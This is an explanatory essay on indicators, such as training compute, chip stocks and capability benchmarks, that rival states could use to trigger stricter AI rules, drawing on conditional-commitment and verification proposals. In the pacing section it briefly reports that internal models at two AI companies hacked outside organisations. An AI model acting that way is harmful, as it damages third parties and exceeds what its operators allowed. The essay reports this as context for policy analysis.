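# Indicators that rival states could use to trigger stricter AI rules

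## What an escalation indicator is and the three tests it has to pass

An escalation indicator is a quantity or event that rival states agree to monitor because they think it tracks how capable or dangerous AI has become. When the quantity reaches a threshold set in advance, or the event occurs, the states take on stricter obligations. They might have to report more to each other, admit inspectors, or limit what their companies build. "Escalation" here refers to these stricter rules, not to military action. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have no such agreement, but the argument in 2026 over whether to slow AI development has made the choice of indicators a practical question.

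Governments usually turn to indicators to escape a dilemma. If they bind themselves early, while they know little about the risks, they may get stuck with rules that do no good, but if they wait for firm evidence, it may come too late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". The problem is older than AI. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) cites Collingridge's 1980 argument that people who cannot foresee a technology's side effects should keep their decisions correctable and monitor the effects closely. A state with a rival also has to worry that if it restrains itself early, the other will use the time to get ahead.

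A conditional commitment of the form "if we observe X, then we will do Y" avoids the choice. The parties agree on Y now, while neither knows when or whether it will apply, and carry it out once they observe X.

### Where conditional commitments come from

One source is Dutch water management. Planners there and elsewhere used to design either the best plan for the most likely future or a plan that would work acceptably in most futures. Both kinds tend to fail when the future turns out differently. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues proposed "adaptive policy pathways" instead. The planner commits to a few actions now, maps out which actions could follow them, and estimates a "sell-by date" for each, the point at which it no longer meets the plan's objectives. That date depends on how the climate and the economy develop. For the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies much of the Netherlands with fresh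 water in dry periods, they estimated that the existing plan would be adequate for about 30 years and that improvements would add about 10 more. The government can therefore put off choosing between, say, storing more water and using less, provided it knows what to watch in the meantime. The planners call the things to watch "signposts" and their critical values "triggers". They hold off on the later actions until a trigger event occurs.

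*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) lists the qualities of a good signpost. It should be measurable, timely and reliable, convince the people who have to act, and connect to the institutions that take the decisions. These qualities can conflict. Signposts close to the cause of a change, such as the sea level, move early and contain less noise. Signposts close to the effect, such as flood damage, are more convincing to officials, but they often depend on rare extremes and so may come too late. The choice matters even among early signposts. Using simulated weather records for a severe climate scenario, the Dutch team found that a measure of summer drought would typically reveal a trend between about 2025 and 2035, while average summer river flow would reveal one only between about 2035 and 2045. The warming was the same in both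 cases, but a planner who relied on river flow would detect the trend about ten years later.

The other source is AI policy. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to devise "if-then commitments" in 2023, explained them the next year in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Under such a commitment, a developer whose model has dangerous capability X must already have safeguards Y working, and it delays its work if they are not ready. In his main example, the "tripwire" is a model's ability to advise a malicious person so well that the person has a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. A developer whose model can do this may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both should not keep the model.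 Testers can't run the real experiment, so they use easier substitutes. Karnofsky therefore suggested leaving a buffer, so that the obligations begin when tests suggest that the model is near the tripwire.

Much of the appeal is political. People who expect the dangerous capability soon can sign because they expect protections soon, and so can people who think it will never arrive, since they expect the commitment to require little beyond some testing.

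If-then commitments spread quickly among companies. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such framework in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that followed. They note that the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. It argued, in part, that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them. It also argued that the old policy gave it a bad incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because crossing one would bring very burdensome duties or even a pause.

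Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gave a third reason in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He now thinks he was wrong to imagine a single "risk line" that a company would cross. Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk from its models was low. After more than nine months of further work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

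A treaty between states would address the complaint about competitors, since its purpose is to get the other side to accept the same rules. It would not address the other two complaints. A government with a valuable AI industry has at least as strong a motive as a company to deny that it has crossed a threshold, and a long period of inconclusive evidence would give it plenty of room to do so.

### Triggers and the two ways they fail

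An indicator is different from a trigger. In a household smoke alarm, the indicator is the density of smoke in the air, which varies throughout the day, and the trigger is the density at which the alarm sounds. When burnt toast sets off the alarm, that is a false trigger, because there is no fire. A missed trigger is a fire that smoulders behind a closed door without setting off the alarm. A more sensitive setting catches more fires but also causes more false triggers. Only a better indicator, perhaps smoke combined with heat, reduces both errors at once.

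False signals lead to misplaced actions and wasted investment, and missed ones leave too little time to respond, so the 2018 Dutch study ties the standard of proof to what is at stake. A weak signal may be enough to justify research and preparation. A large flood barrier normally requires a strong signal, although officials might still act on a weak one if building takes 20 or 30 years and the harm from being late is great. By the same reasoning, states could attach light duties, such as notifying each other, to a sensitive trigger and reserve heavy duties for a trigger that is rarely wrong. They would still disagree about how sensitive to make the triggers, because the state that is ahead in AI has more to lose from a false trigger, since the new limits would reduce its lead.

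There are five main candidates for the indicator, and they run roughly from causes to effects:

- Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation on numbers with decimals.
- A chip stock is all the AI chips that a state or company holds, usually expressed in H100-equivalents, that is, as multiples of the power of one Nvidia H100 chip.
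- Capability evaluations are tests of what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software or carrying out AI research.
- Incident reports are accounts of events in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it.
- Economic signals are changes in things like employment, output or company revenue that would follow if AI took over a growing share of work.

### The three tests

The first test is whether a rival can observe the indicator without intrusive access, meaning entry to sites, machines, models or records that could expose secrets. The Dutch criterion of measurability leaves open who does the measuring, because it hardly matters within the Netherlands. It matters a great deal between rivals, because a foreign government may not know a number that a company can easily read off its own servers. That government has only its satellites and signals intelligence, which diplomats call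 national technical means, and whatever the other side chooses to tell it.

An indicator also has to move early. Its lead time, the time between its crossing the trigger and the harm it warns of, has to be longer than the parties need to respond. Two governments would have to confirm the reading, agree that the obligation has begun, and get their companies to comply. How long they would have is uncertain, mostly because of AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to do the research that produces better AI systems. An August 2026 report by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, used as its yardstick Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose release marked a significant jump in hacking ability. In the most worrying scenarios, jumps at least that large could come every week or even every day. A month's warning would then cover about four to thirty of them.

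Lastly, the indicator should be hard to dispute. A government that would rather not act can claim that the number is wrong, or accept the number and dispute what it means. China's state broadcaster gave an early example of the second objection in a post before talks planned for September 2026. According to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the post asked for a distinction between a "genuine security threat" and what is "merely technological competition". The Center, a think tank that favours talks, would accept this as a starting point, but it concedes that a party can always find ways to refuse to agree on a definition. An indicator that produces many false triggers is also easier to dispute, because a government can cite past false alarms as a reason to ignore the next alarm.

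Passing all three tests is necessary but not sufficient, because the tests are meant for choosing among indicators that already have some claim to track the danger. The date of the next new moon is public, known years ahead and beyond dispute, but it would be useless as a trigger for AI rules. *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* (2019), a later paper on the same planning methods, puts relevance first among its criteria, ahead of observability, completeness and parsimony.

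A single government can use an indicator that doesn't pass all three tests. The Dutch asked ten experts from their own research institutes to watch for signals. Nobody involved gains by hiding the sea level, and if the experts disagree, the government can listen to them and then decide. Similarly, a regulator of AI companies could use an indicator that fails the first and third tests, because it can demand records it cannot see and overrule a company that disputes the result. Allies can't overrule each other, but they already share secrets and are more willing than rivals to take each other's word.

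Rivals have no such substitutes. If one of them cannot see the indicator, it has to rely on the other's honesty, which it doubts. If they disagree about the reading, there is no judge whom both accept, and the side that would lose from the new limits has an incentive to prolong the dispute. A long dispute uses up lead time, so an indicator that is easy to dispute has to come earlier to be useful. But the Dutch experience suggests that earlier indicators are often less convincing.

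The Center for American Progress argues that the two countries do not need mutual trust, only a shared understanding of how bad it would be to lose control of advanced AI. That seems to explain why they might want an agreement. It explains less well why they would keep one, because each could prefer that the other slow down while it quietly continues. Without the trust that allies have, each side has to rely on what it can observe.

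### The 2026 argument over pacing

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this was a request to prepare the means of slowing down, not a call to slow down immediately. The signatories said that competitive pressure keeps each company and each country from slowing down alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls it, because each party does better by racing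 whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both slow down.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". The timing partly reflected a month in which both companies disclosed that internal models had hacked outside organisations. They paused training on new models, strengthened their safeguards and then largely resumed training. Anthropic said it wanted the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", but neither company introduced a formal pause.

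The letter did not define "pace", and the Institute for Progress tried to do so with an if-then commitment. Analysts would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company exceeded a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power to safety research or to spreading existing AI more widely. The Institute hoped that concrete thresholds would allow a compromise between people who disagree about how fast AI can improve. Karnofsky had the same hope for tripwires in 2024.

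"We can't pause," Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said on 8 September. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) reports that he added, at an event hosted by the news site Breitbart, that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled ahead on AI. When Amodei and other company leaders called for pacing later that week, China's foreign ministry dismissed it as "fearmongering". Bessent had softened a little by October. International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) reports that he criticised "alarmism" but accepted that more cooperation with China was desirable. By then, Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, though Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails, according to *US and China should stay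 clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Taken at face value, Bessent's objection is to going first. A conditional commitment requires neither country to go first, so it would meet that objection if Washington could verify for itself that China was keeping its side. The Center for American Progress allows for a more pessimistic reading, in which the United States would refuse to slow down even if China agreed to. In that case, no choice of indicator would help.

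Even the companies that want pacing have not settled what to measure. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) puts settling that ahead of every other step. Leicht asks whether the standard should concern model capabilities, the allocation of computing power, or how a company divides its resources between running current models and developing new ones. Amodei had already published his ideas, but Leicht had heard little substantive engagement with them from the rest of the industry.

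## The case for counting inputs: training compute and chip stocks

One answer to Leicht's question about what to measure is to count the hardware and the arithmetic it performs, which requires no understanding of the models. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five reasons for checking AI agreements through computing power: developers cannot build the most capable models without it, outsiders can detect it, governments can withhold it, engineers can measure it, and only a few companies have much of it.

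Inputs are unusually convenient for an escalation agreement because governments can withhold them. If two states agree to tighten their rules when either holds more than a certain number of chips, the stricter rule can apply to the chips themselves, for instance by stopping further deliveries. A serious accident or a jump in unemployment might be better evidence of danger, but a government can't simply stop either one.

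*Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that the physicist Anthony Aguirre expanded in 2025, contrasts hardware with software, which people can copy for almost nothing, send across a border and change in moments. Aguirre compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and very hard to produce.

### Two ways to calculate training compute

Training compute is a total, whereas a chip's speed is a rate, in FLOP per second. One way to calculate the total starts from the design of the model:

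training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text from which it learns. For each token, the computer performs about six operations per parameter, about two (a multiplication and an addition) to produce the model's prediction and about four to work out how the parameter should change. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, uses about 37 billion parameters on any one token, and its developer trained it on about 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 37 billion by 14.8 trillion gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations (FLOP). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives 3 × 10^24 for the same model.

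The other way starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend part of the time waiting for data. Scher and colleagues consider 16 H100 chips, each of which can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. At 50% utilisation, together they perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, so they reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and would need two years to reach 10^24.

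The design method requires the size of the model and of its training data, which companies guard. A cloud provider can supply the facts needed for the hardware method without looking at the model. Because chips cannot exceed their peak speed, a rival that knows only how many chips ran and for how long can also calculate an upper limit on training compute.

Neither method is exact, but the rapid growth of training compute makes precision less important. Heim and Koessler (2024) reported in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the compute used to train leading models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, a 30% error in the count would shift the date on which a developer crosses a threshold by a little over two months.

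### Why regulators chose compute

Heim and Koessler, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, defended the use of compute thresholds in American and European rules. They start from "scaling laws", the finding that a model's loss (its average error in predicting data) falls in a regular way as training compute rises. Models with lower loss are usually more capable, and more capable models can do more harm because people can misuse them for more dangerous purposes and rely on them more heavily.

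None of these relationships is tight. Some abilities appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly, and the harm from a model also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler called training compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

Heim and Koessler still preferred training compute as a first filter, mostly for practical reasons. A developer has to plan a large training run in detail, so it knows roughly how much compute the run will use before it begins. Measuring compute costs little, and a cloud provider can check the figure without learning anything about the model's design or data. A compute threshold also exempts small companies, because large runs are expensive. At the rental prices of the time, Heim and Koessler estimated that the chips would cost about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for one of 10^26.

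Compute is also harder to game than a test score. A developer can tune a model to score lower on one test while leaving it almost as capable. But a developer that uses less compute to stay under a threshold normally ends up with a weaker model, the outcome the threshold is meant to produce. Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability, but Heim and Koessler regarded this as ordinary progress, not evasion.

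Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) add in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that a test for dangerous capabilities finds only the dangers somebody thought to test for. A compute threshold applies whether or not anyone has imagined a model's most dangerous ability. That seems to be the best argument for compute, although for the same reason the threshold also applies to large models with no dangerous abilities.

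Because of such false triggers, Heim and Koessler would attach mainly light duties to compute, such as notifying the government and testing the model. A threshold could also trigger some precautions that the developer may drop if they prove unnecessary. Test results would then determine which lasting restrictions apply. They wrote when pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, determined most of what a model could do. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that developers were already turning to methods that use more compute when the model answers.

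### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation.

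In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, but states have since adopted the same threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers developers that train models above it. They must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses 10^26.

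An early draft of a Chinese AI law, which Heim and Koessler cite, listed training compute among the criteria for identifying "critical AI" that would need stronger safeguards. Negotiators on both sides would therefore be familiar with the idea.

None of these laws forbids a developer from crossing its compute threshold. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a threshold this way, as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says thresholds are popular mainly because they make it easy, if imperfectly, to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. An escalation indicator has to do something close to this, but a rival government, unlike a regulator, can't demand the developer's own figures.

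### A thousandfold disagreement

Proposals for international agreements go further than the laws and would ban training above some level. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight such proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*. The four that specify a threshold are Aguirre's essay, the papers by Al Ramiah and Scher, and *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Groups of chips licensed or monitored above |
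|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | not specified | not specified |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | about 100 H100-equivalents |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | about 1,000 H100-equivalents |

Al Ramiah and colleagues offer their figure only as an example of an "initial ceiling", and everyone proposing a limit expects negotiators to revise the numbers. Even so, the strictest ban would start at 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of the 10^27 that the most permissive ones would allow. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the chips for a training run would cost about $700,000 at the lower limit and about $700 million at the higher one. With training compute growing fourfold a year, leading developers would cross the higher limit about five years after the lower one.

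Some of the spread comes from different aims. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Since nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, they chose a level at which they expect no danger with current methods, and left a margin for better methods. They counted 50 to 100 existing models above that level in mid-2025. As a precedent, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. Aguirre intends his cap to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and accepts that some powerful and dangerous systems might remain possible below it.

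Different aims don't explain all of it. *Taking control* (2023), a paper Miotti co-wrote, proposed a global cap of 10^24 FLOP, "around the size of ChatGPT". His 2025 plan had the same purpose, preventing human extinction, but set the cap a thousand times higher, presumably because models above the first cap had become common without causing a catastrophe.

The numbers vary so much because nobody has found an amount of compute at which models abruptly become dangerous. All four bans begin at round powers of ten, which suggests that the numbers were chosen more for convenience than by measurement. LawAI, a think tank on AI law, made a similar point in comments on a California policy report, writing that "typically there isn't a clear category shift after you cross over some talismanic number". It did not see this as a good reason to give up thresholds, because governments draw lines across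 continuous quantities in other fields too.

Arms control also relies on arbitrary numbers. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, though a test of 151 is hardly more dangerous than one of 149. Scher and colleagues argue that numerical caps help prevent arguments over the meaning of words. That is a fair defence of an arbitrary number once the parties have agreed on it.

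Reaching agreement is harder, since neither side can prove by measurement that the other's proposed threshold is wrong, and each can favor the threshold that restricts the other. A ban starting at 10^25 FLOP would not have covered DeepSeek-V3 or its successor DeepSeek-R1, which used roughly 3 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP, but one starting at 10^24 would have covered both. Negotiators in Washington and Beijing would both know which of their own companies' models a proposed threshold would cover.

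An escalation trigger also has to be higher than the training compute developers already use. If they have crossed it by the time the parties sign, the obligation starts at once instead of being conditional. This rules out 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP as triggers, and perhaps 10^27 as well. A common estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the fourfold annual growth continued from there, the largest runs passed 10^27 in early 2026.

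The parties would therefore have to choose a new number and keep revising it. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel use broad capability tests to do so, lowering the threshold when a model matches the earlier best performance with less compute. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of a technical body could change a threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it. The United States and China would be the council's first members, each with a veto, so a revision that hurt either of them would probably lapse.

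### Measuring a stock of chips

Counting chips avoids, at least at first, the question of how much training is too much, because it measures what a state owns. The count needs a common unit, since a state may own several generations of chips from several makers. Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The older Nvidia A100 performs 312 trillion, so 1,000 A100s count as about 315 H100-equivalents.

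The unit leaves out a chip's memory and how fast it exchanges data with other chips, both of which affect training. Al Ramiah and colleagues considered measuring these but judged such measures too complex and variable for a clear trigger, though useful in secondary checks. Scher and colleagues also regard computing speed as the most important single measure, but they add a limit on total memory to stop anyone from assembling a large training system out of slow chips with a lot of memory.

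Using largely public information, the research institute Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. Estimating the compute used in every large training run this well would be much harder, because companies increasingly keep the details of their training secret.

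### The firms that make the chips

Such a count is possible because so few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs the great majority of them. Producing one takes several steps, and at most of them a verifier would have one to three firms to watch:

- ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon.
- TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to manufacture about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Most come from a single generation of its technology, which probably only two or three plants can produce.
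- SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor.
- TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory, and no other company offers it at a comparable scale.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the number of fabrication plants needed for AI chips at fewer than 20. Current AI chips are recognisable by their large memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, so inspectors at these plants would not have to track every phone or car chip.

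This concentration, however, favors the United States over China. The important firms are in the United States or in places that depend on it for their security, so Washington can learn a good deal about the chips China imports. Beijing has no similar hold over American companies' suppliers. Washington has also used the same bottlenecks to restrict China's access to chips, and the UN board concedes that existing export controls make compute a contested basis for verification. In response, China is building its own supply chain, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it already produces some notable AI chips. The more chips China makes itself, the less outsiders can learn from TSMC's deliveries, so the argument from concentration is likely to weaken over time.

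Taiwan is a further difficulty because Beijing does not recognise it as a state and would object to its signing a treaty as one. Scher and colleagues point to Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear energy. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

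### A running account of chips

With production under observation, the parties could keep an account for each state, much as a warehouse does:

current stock = opening declaration + production + imports − exports − retirements

Suppose a state declares one million H100-equivalents in January. Over the year it produces 150,000, imports 400,000, exports none and destroys 50,000, so it should have 1.5 million in December. If inspectors find only 1.4 million, the state has to explain where the other 100,000 went. If the parties have set a trigger at two million, they can also use orders and factory output to estimate when the state will reach it.

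Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, every party has 120 days to submit a register of all groups of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, with their location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, so that inspectors can watch. Tracking of new chips runs from the fabrication plant to installation. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction, and its owner may not resell the parts without permission. Otherwise, a state could report working chips as broken and send them to a secret site.

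Al Ramiah and colleagues propose tracking individual chips. Each would receive a cryptographic identifier at the factory, and a central registry would record every change of owner and location. They compare this with Intelsat, a satellite operator, which can keep track of satellites because there are few of them. Factories produce millions of AI chips a year, and a person can carry one in a bag, so the registry would have to be largely automatic.

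A state's opening declaration of its chip stock is the least reliable entry in the count. Production and imports pass through a handful of companies, but the opening figure depends on what the state admits to having bought before the count began. A chip left out of that figure will not appear in any later entry. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of hidden chips, not their share of the total. They therefore reject the objection that AI chips last only a few years and that new ones will soon outnumber the old.

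They are right about a ban. A state that wants to be sure nobody is training a forbidden model has to find every sizeable hidden cluster, which is very hard. An indicator can tolerate more error. If a state hides 100,000 chips and the trigger is set at two million, the stricter rules begin when its true stock reaches 2.1 million, 5% above the threshold. Chip stocks are therefore better suited to deciding when stricter rules begin than to proving afterwards that everybody obeys them. But the stricter rules may well include a ban, in which case the hidden chips would matter.

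### Why chips and not data centres

Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips, although data centres are an obvious alternative because they are large enough for satellites to see. MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 restatement of their paper, gives the same advice, but it is not independent confirmation because Scher and Thiergart are also from MIRI.

Their first concern is distributed training, in which several sites train the same model. Developers currently train large models in one or a few data centres. A state that wanted to avoid attention could divide 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000 each, which would be much harder to detect than one large site. Even if the run then cost 30% more, a figure they use for illustration, a government could afford it. A count based on deliveries would give the same total however the owner distributed the chips.

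Data centres are also too broad a target for an AI agreement. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, work other than AI used more than 80% of data centres' electricity. Inspectors with a right to enter every medium-sized data centre would spend most of their time in buildings without AI chips, some of which would house classified government networks. Few states would agree to such inspections. Inspectors would need to know whether a building contained AI chips and what those chips were doing, so it is simpler to start from the chips.

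The last argument is that chips come from a few known factories, while almost any construction firm can put up a building. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor data centre construction for extra information, and they think this monitoring might be enough for a government regulating its own companies.

Chips are also easier to verify than training runs. A run ends after weeks or months and leaves behind a file. A company can conceal a run by lying about what its chips were doing or by splitting it into smaller runs that each stay below the threshold. To detect the lie, a verifier might have to repeat part of the work on computers that both governments trust, and no such computers exist yet. Chips are physical objects, so an inspector can count them at any point in their lives without learning what they compute.

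### Capacity and use

A chip stock is easier to observe than training compute but gives less information, because it measures how much training a state could do rather than how much it is doing. The hardware formula shows how long a given stock would take to reach a given amount of training compute. At 50% utilisation and with 16-bit numbers, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 234 days to perform 10^27 operations, and a million would need about 23. But the owner of the million chips may be using nearly all of them to answer customers' questions rather than to train a model.

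The two indicators therefore fail in different ways. A trigger based on chip stocks would fire falsely if a country built a large cloud industry to run existing models, and would not fire if a government with a modest stock put all of it into one dangerous project. A trigger based on training compute would avoid that false alarm, and would fire for the dangerous project if the training run were large enough. But it would not fire if a company used its chips to run thousands of copies of a finished model as researchers. That is a serious omission, because supporters of pacing most want to control AI R&D automation, and much of it consists of running models and small experiments. The size of a state's chip stock at least sets an upper limit on how many such copies it can run.

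Biden's order used both measures, requiring companies to report large training runs and computing clusters above a certain speed. Heim and Koessler describe the cluster requirement as a rule about "the mere possession of computing infrastructure". The proposed agreements also combine the two measures. Scher and colleagues chose their limit of 16 unmonitored H100s so that a forbidden training run on such a cluster would take two years, which is impractical. Miotti and colleagues would forbid any cluster faster than 10^19 FLOP per second. A cluster at that limit would need about three years to reach their training cap of 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher, so a cluster just below it could reach the same cap in under four months. He relies more on security features inside the chips, which would limit each user to a licensed amount of computing.

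To track how chips are used as well as how many there are, Scher and Thiergart suggest accounting for chip-hours. A data centre's operator logs what its chips have done, a verifier confirms as much of the log as possible, and both check whether the unconfirmed hours would be enough for a banned training run. A site with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the verifier confirms all but 600,000 of them, less than 3% remain unexplained, but at 50% utilisation these are enough for about 10^24 operations, the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. If the ban began at 10^27, the log would be unnecessary, because the whole site would take more than six years to reach that level. A lower threshold leaves a larger safety margin, but checking it requires a nearly complete record of chip use, which a rival is unlikely to hand over.

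## The case for measuring what models can do

Unexplained chip-hours worry a rival state because someone might use them to build a dangerous AI system, such as one that can break into a power grid or speed up weapons research. Supporters of capability triggers would measure these abilities directly. The stricter rules would begin when a model can do something dangerous, regardless of how much computing power was used to train it.

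Better methods keep weakening the link between compute and ability. Suppose American negotiators in 2023 had wanted to know when a Chinese company matched GPT-4, and had set a trigger at GPT-4's training compute, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 outperformed the original GPT-4 in December 2024 with about a seventh of that compute, so it would have met a trigger based on GPT-4's test scores but not the one based on compute.

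Training compute also doesn't measure the gains from letting a finished model work longer on each problem. Nor does it reflect how much a model gains from distillation, which means training it on a stronger model's outputs. A competitor can use distillation to get much of the stronger model's ability with much less compute. Capability tests can detect the gains in both cases. Using them as the trigger also avoids imposing stricter rules on large models that can do nothing dangerous.

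Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues raised the main difficulty, which is that a test finds only the dangers somebody thought to test for. One response is to measure general ability, on the assumption that a model far ahead of its predecessors in most subjects has probably gained some dangerous abilities too. Another is to measure the ability to do AI research, since a company whose models can do that may soon build models with many other abilities. These measures could still miss a new danger, but it would be less likely to emerge while every indicator looked normal.

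### How a test result becomes a number

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers can mark, and a model's result on it is usually a percentage. A single benchmark makes a poor trigger, because leading models soon score close to 100% and it can't register any further progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this by merging many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI, the institute that counted the world's AI chips, gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. It then looks for the values that best fit all the known results to a formula:

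expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score about 73%, and one 20 points above it about 88%. Epoch can add harder benchmarks as models approach perfect scores on the old ones. It can also compare two models that never took the same test, if other models' scores link the tests. The zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

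In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 points, five more than the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Six days later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record. Epoch estimated in September that the best score had been rising about 14 points a year, so five points equal about four months of progress at that pace.

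Converting points into months lets negotiators set a trigger on the speed of progress as well as its level, but the conversion is rough. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives an example, using scores read off a chart by eye. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February 2026, and its Mythos Preview scored about 161 two months later. An eight-point gain had previously taken about six months, which implies a threefold speed-up. Anthropic's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.86 to 4.28 times, and the highest would mean 8.6 months of progress in two months.

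Epoch AI looked for a speed-up across the industry and found strong evidence for it in three of the four measures it examined. The best fit treats "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, as a separate group that improves two to three times as fast as other models. Several other curves fit about as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

One of the measures that sped up was the "time horizon", devised by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests leading AI models. Testers time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then record how often a model succeeds on tasks of each length. They fit a curve to the results to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which is its time horizon. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, puts the doubling time at around seven months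 historically and about three and a half months since 2024. Going from tasks of one working day to tasks of a working month takes a little over four doublings, which would take about 15 months at the faster pace and 31 at the slower one.

A measure in hours of skilled work is easier to explain to a minister than one in index points. It gets less certain as models improve, though, because testers would have to pay people to spend weeks on each of the longest tasks.

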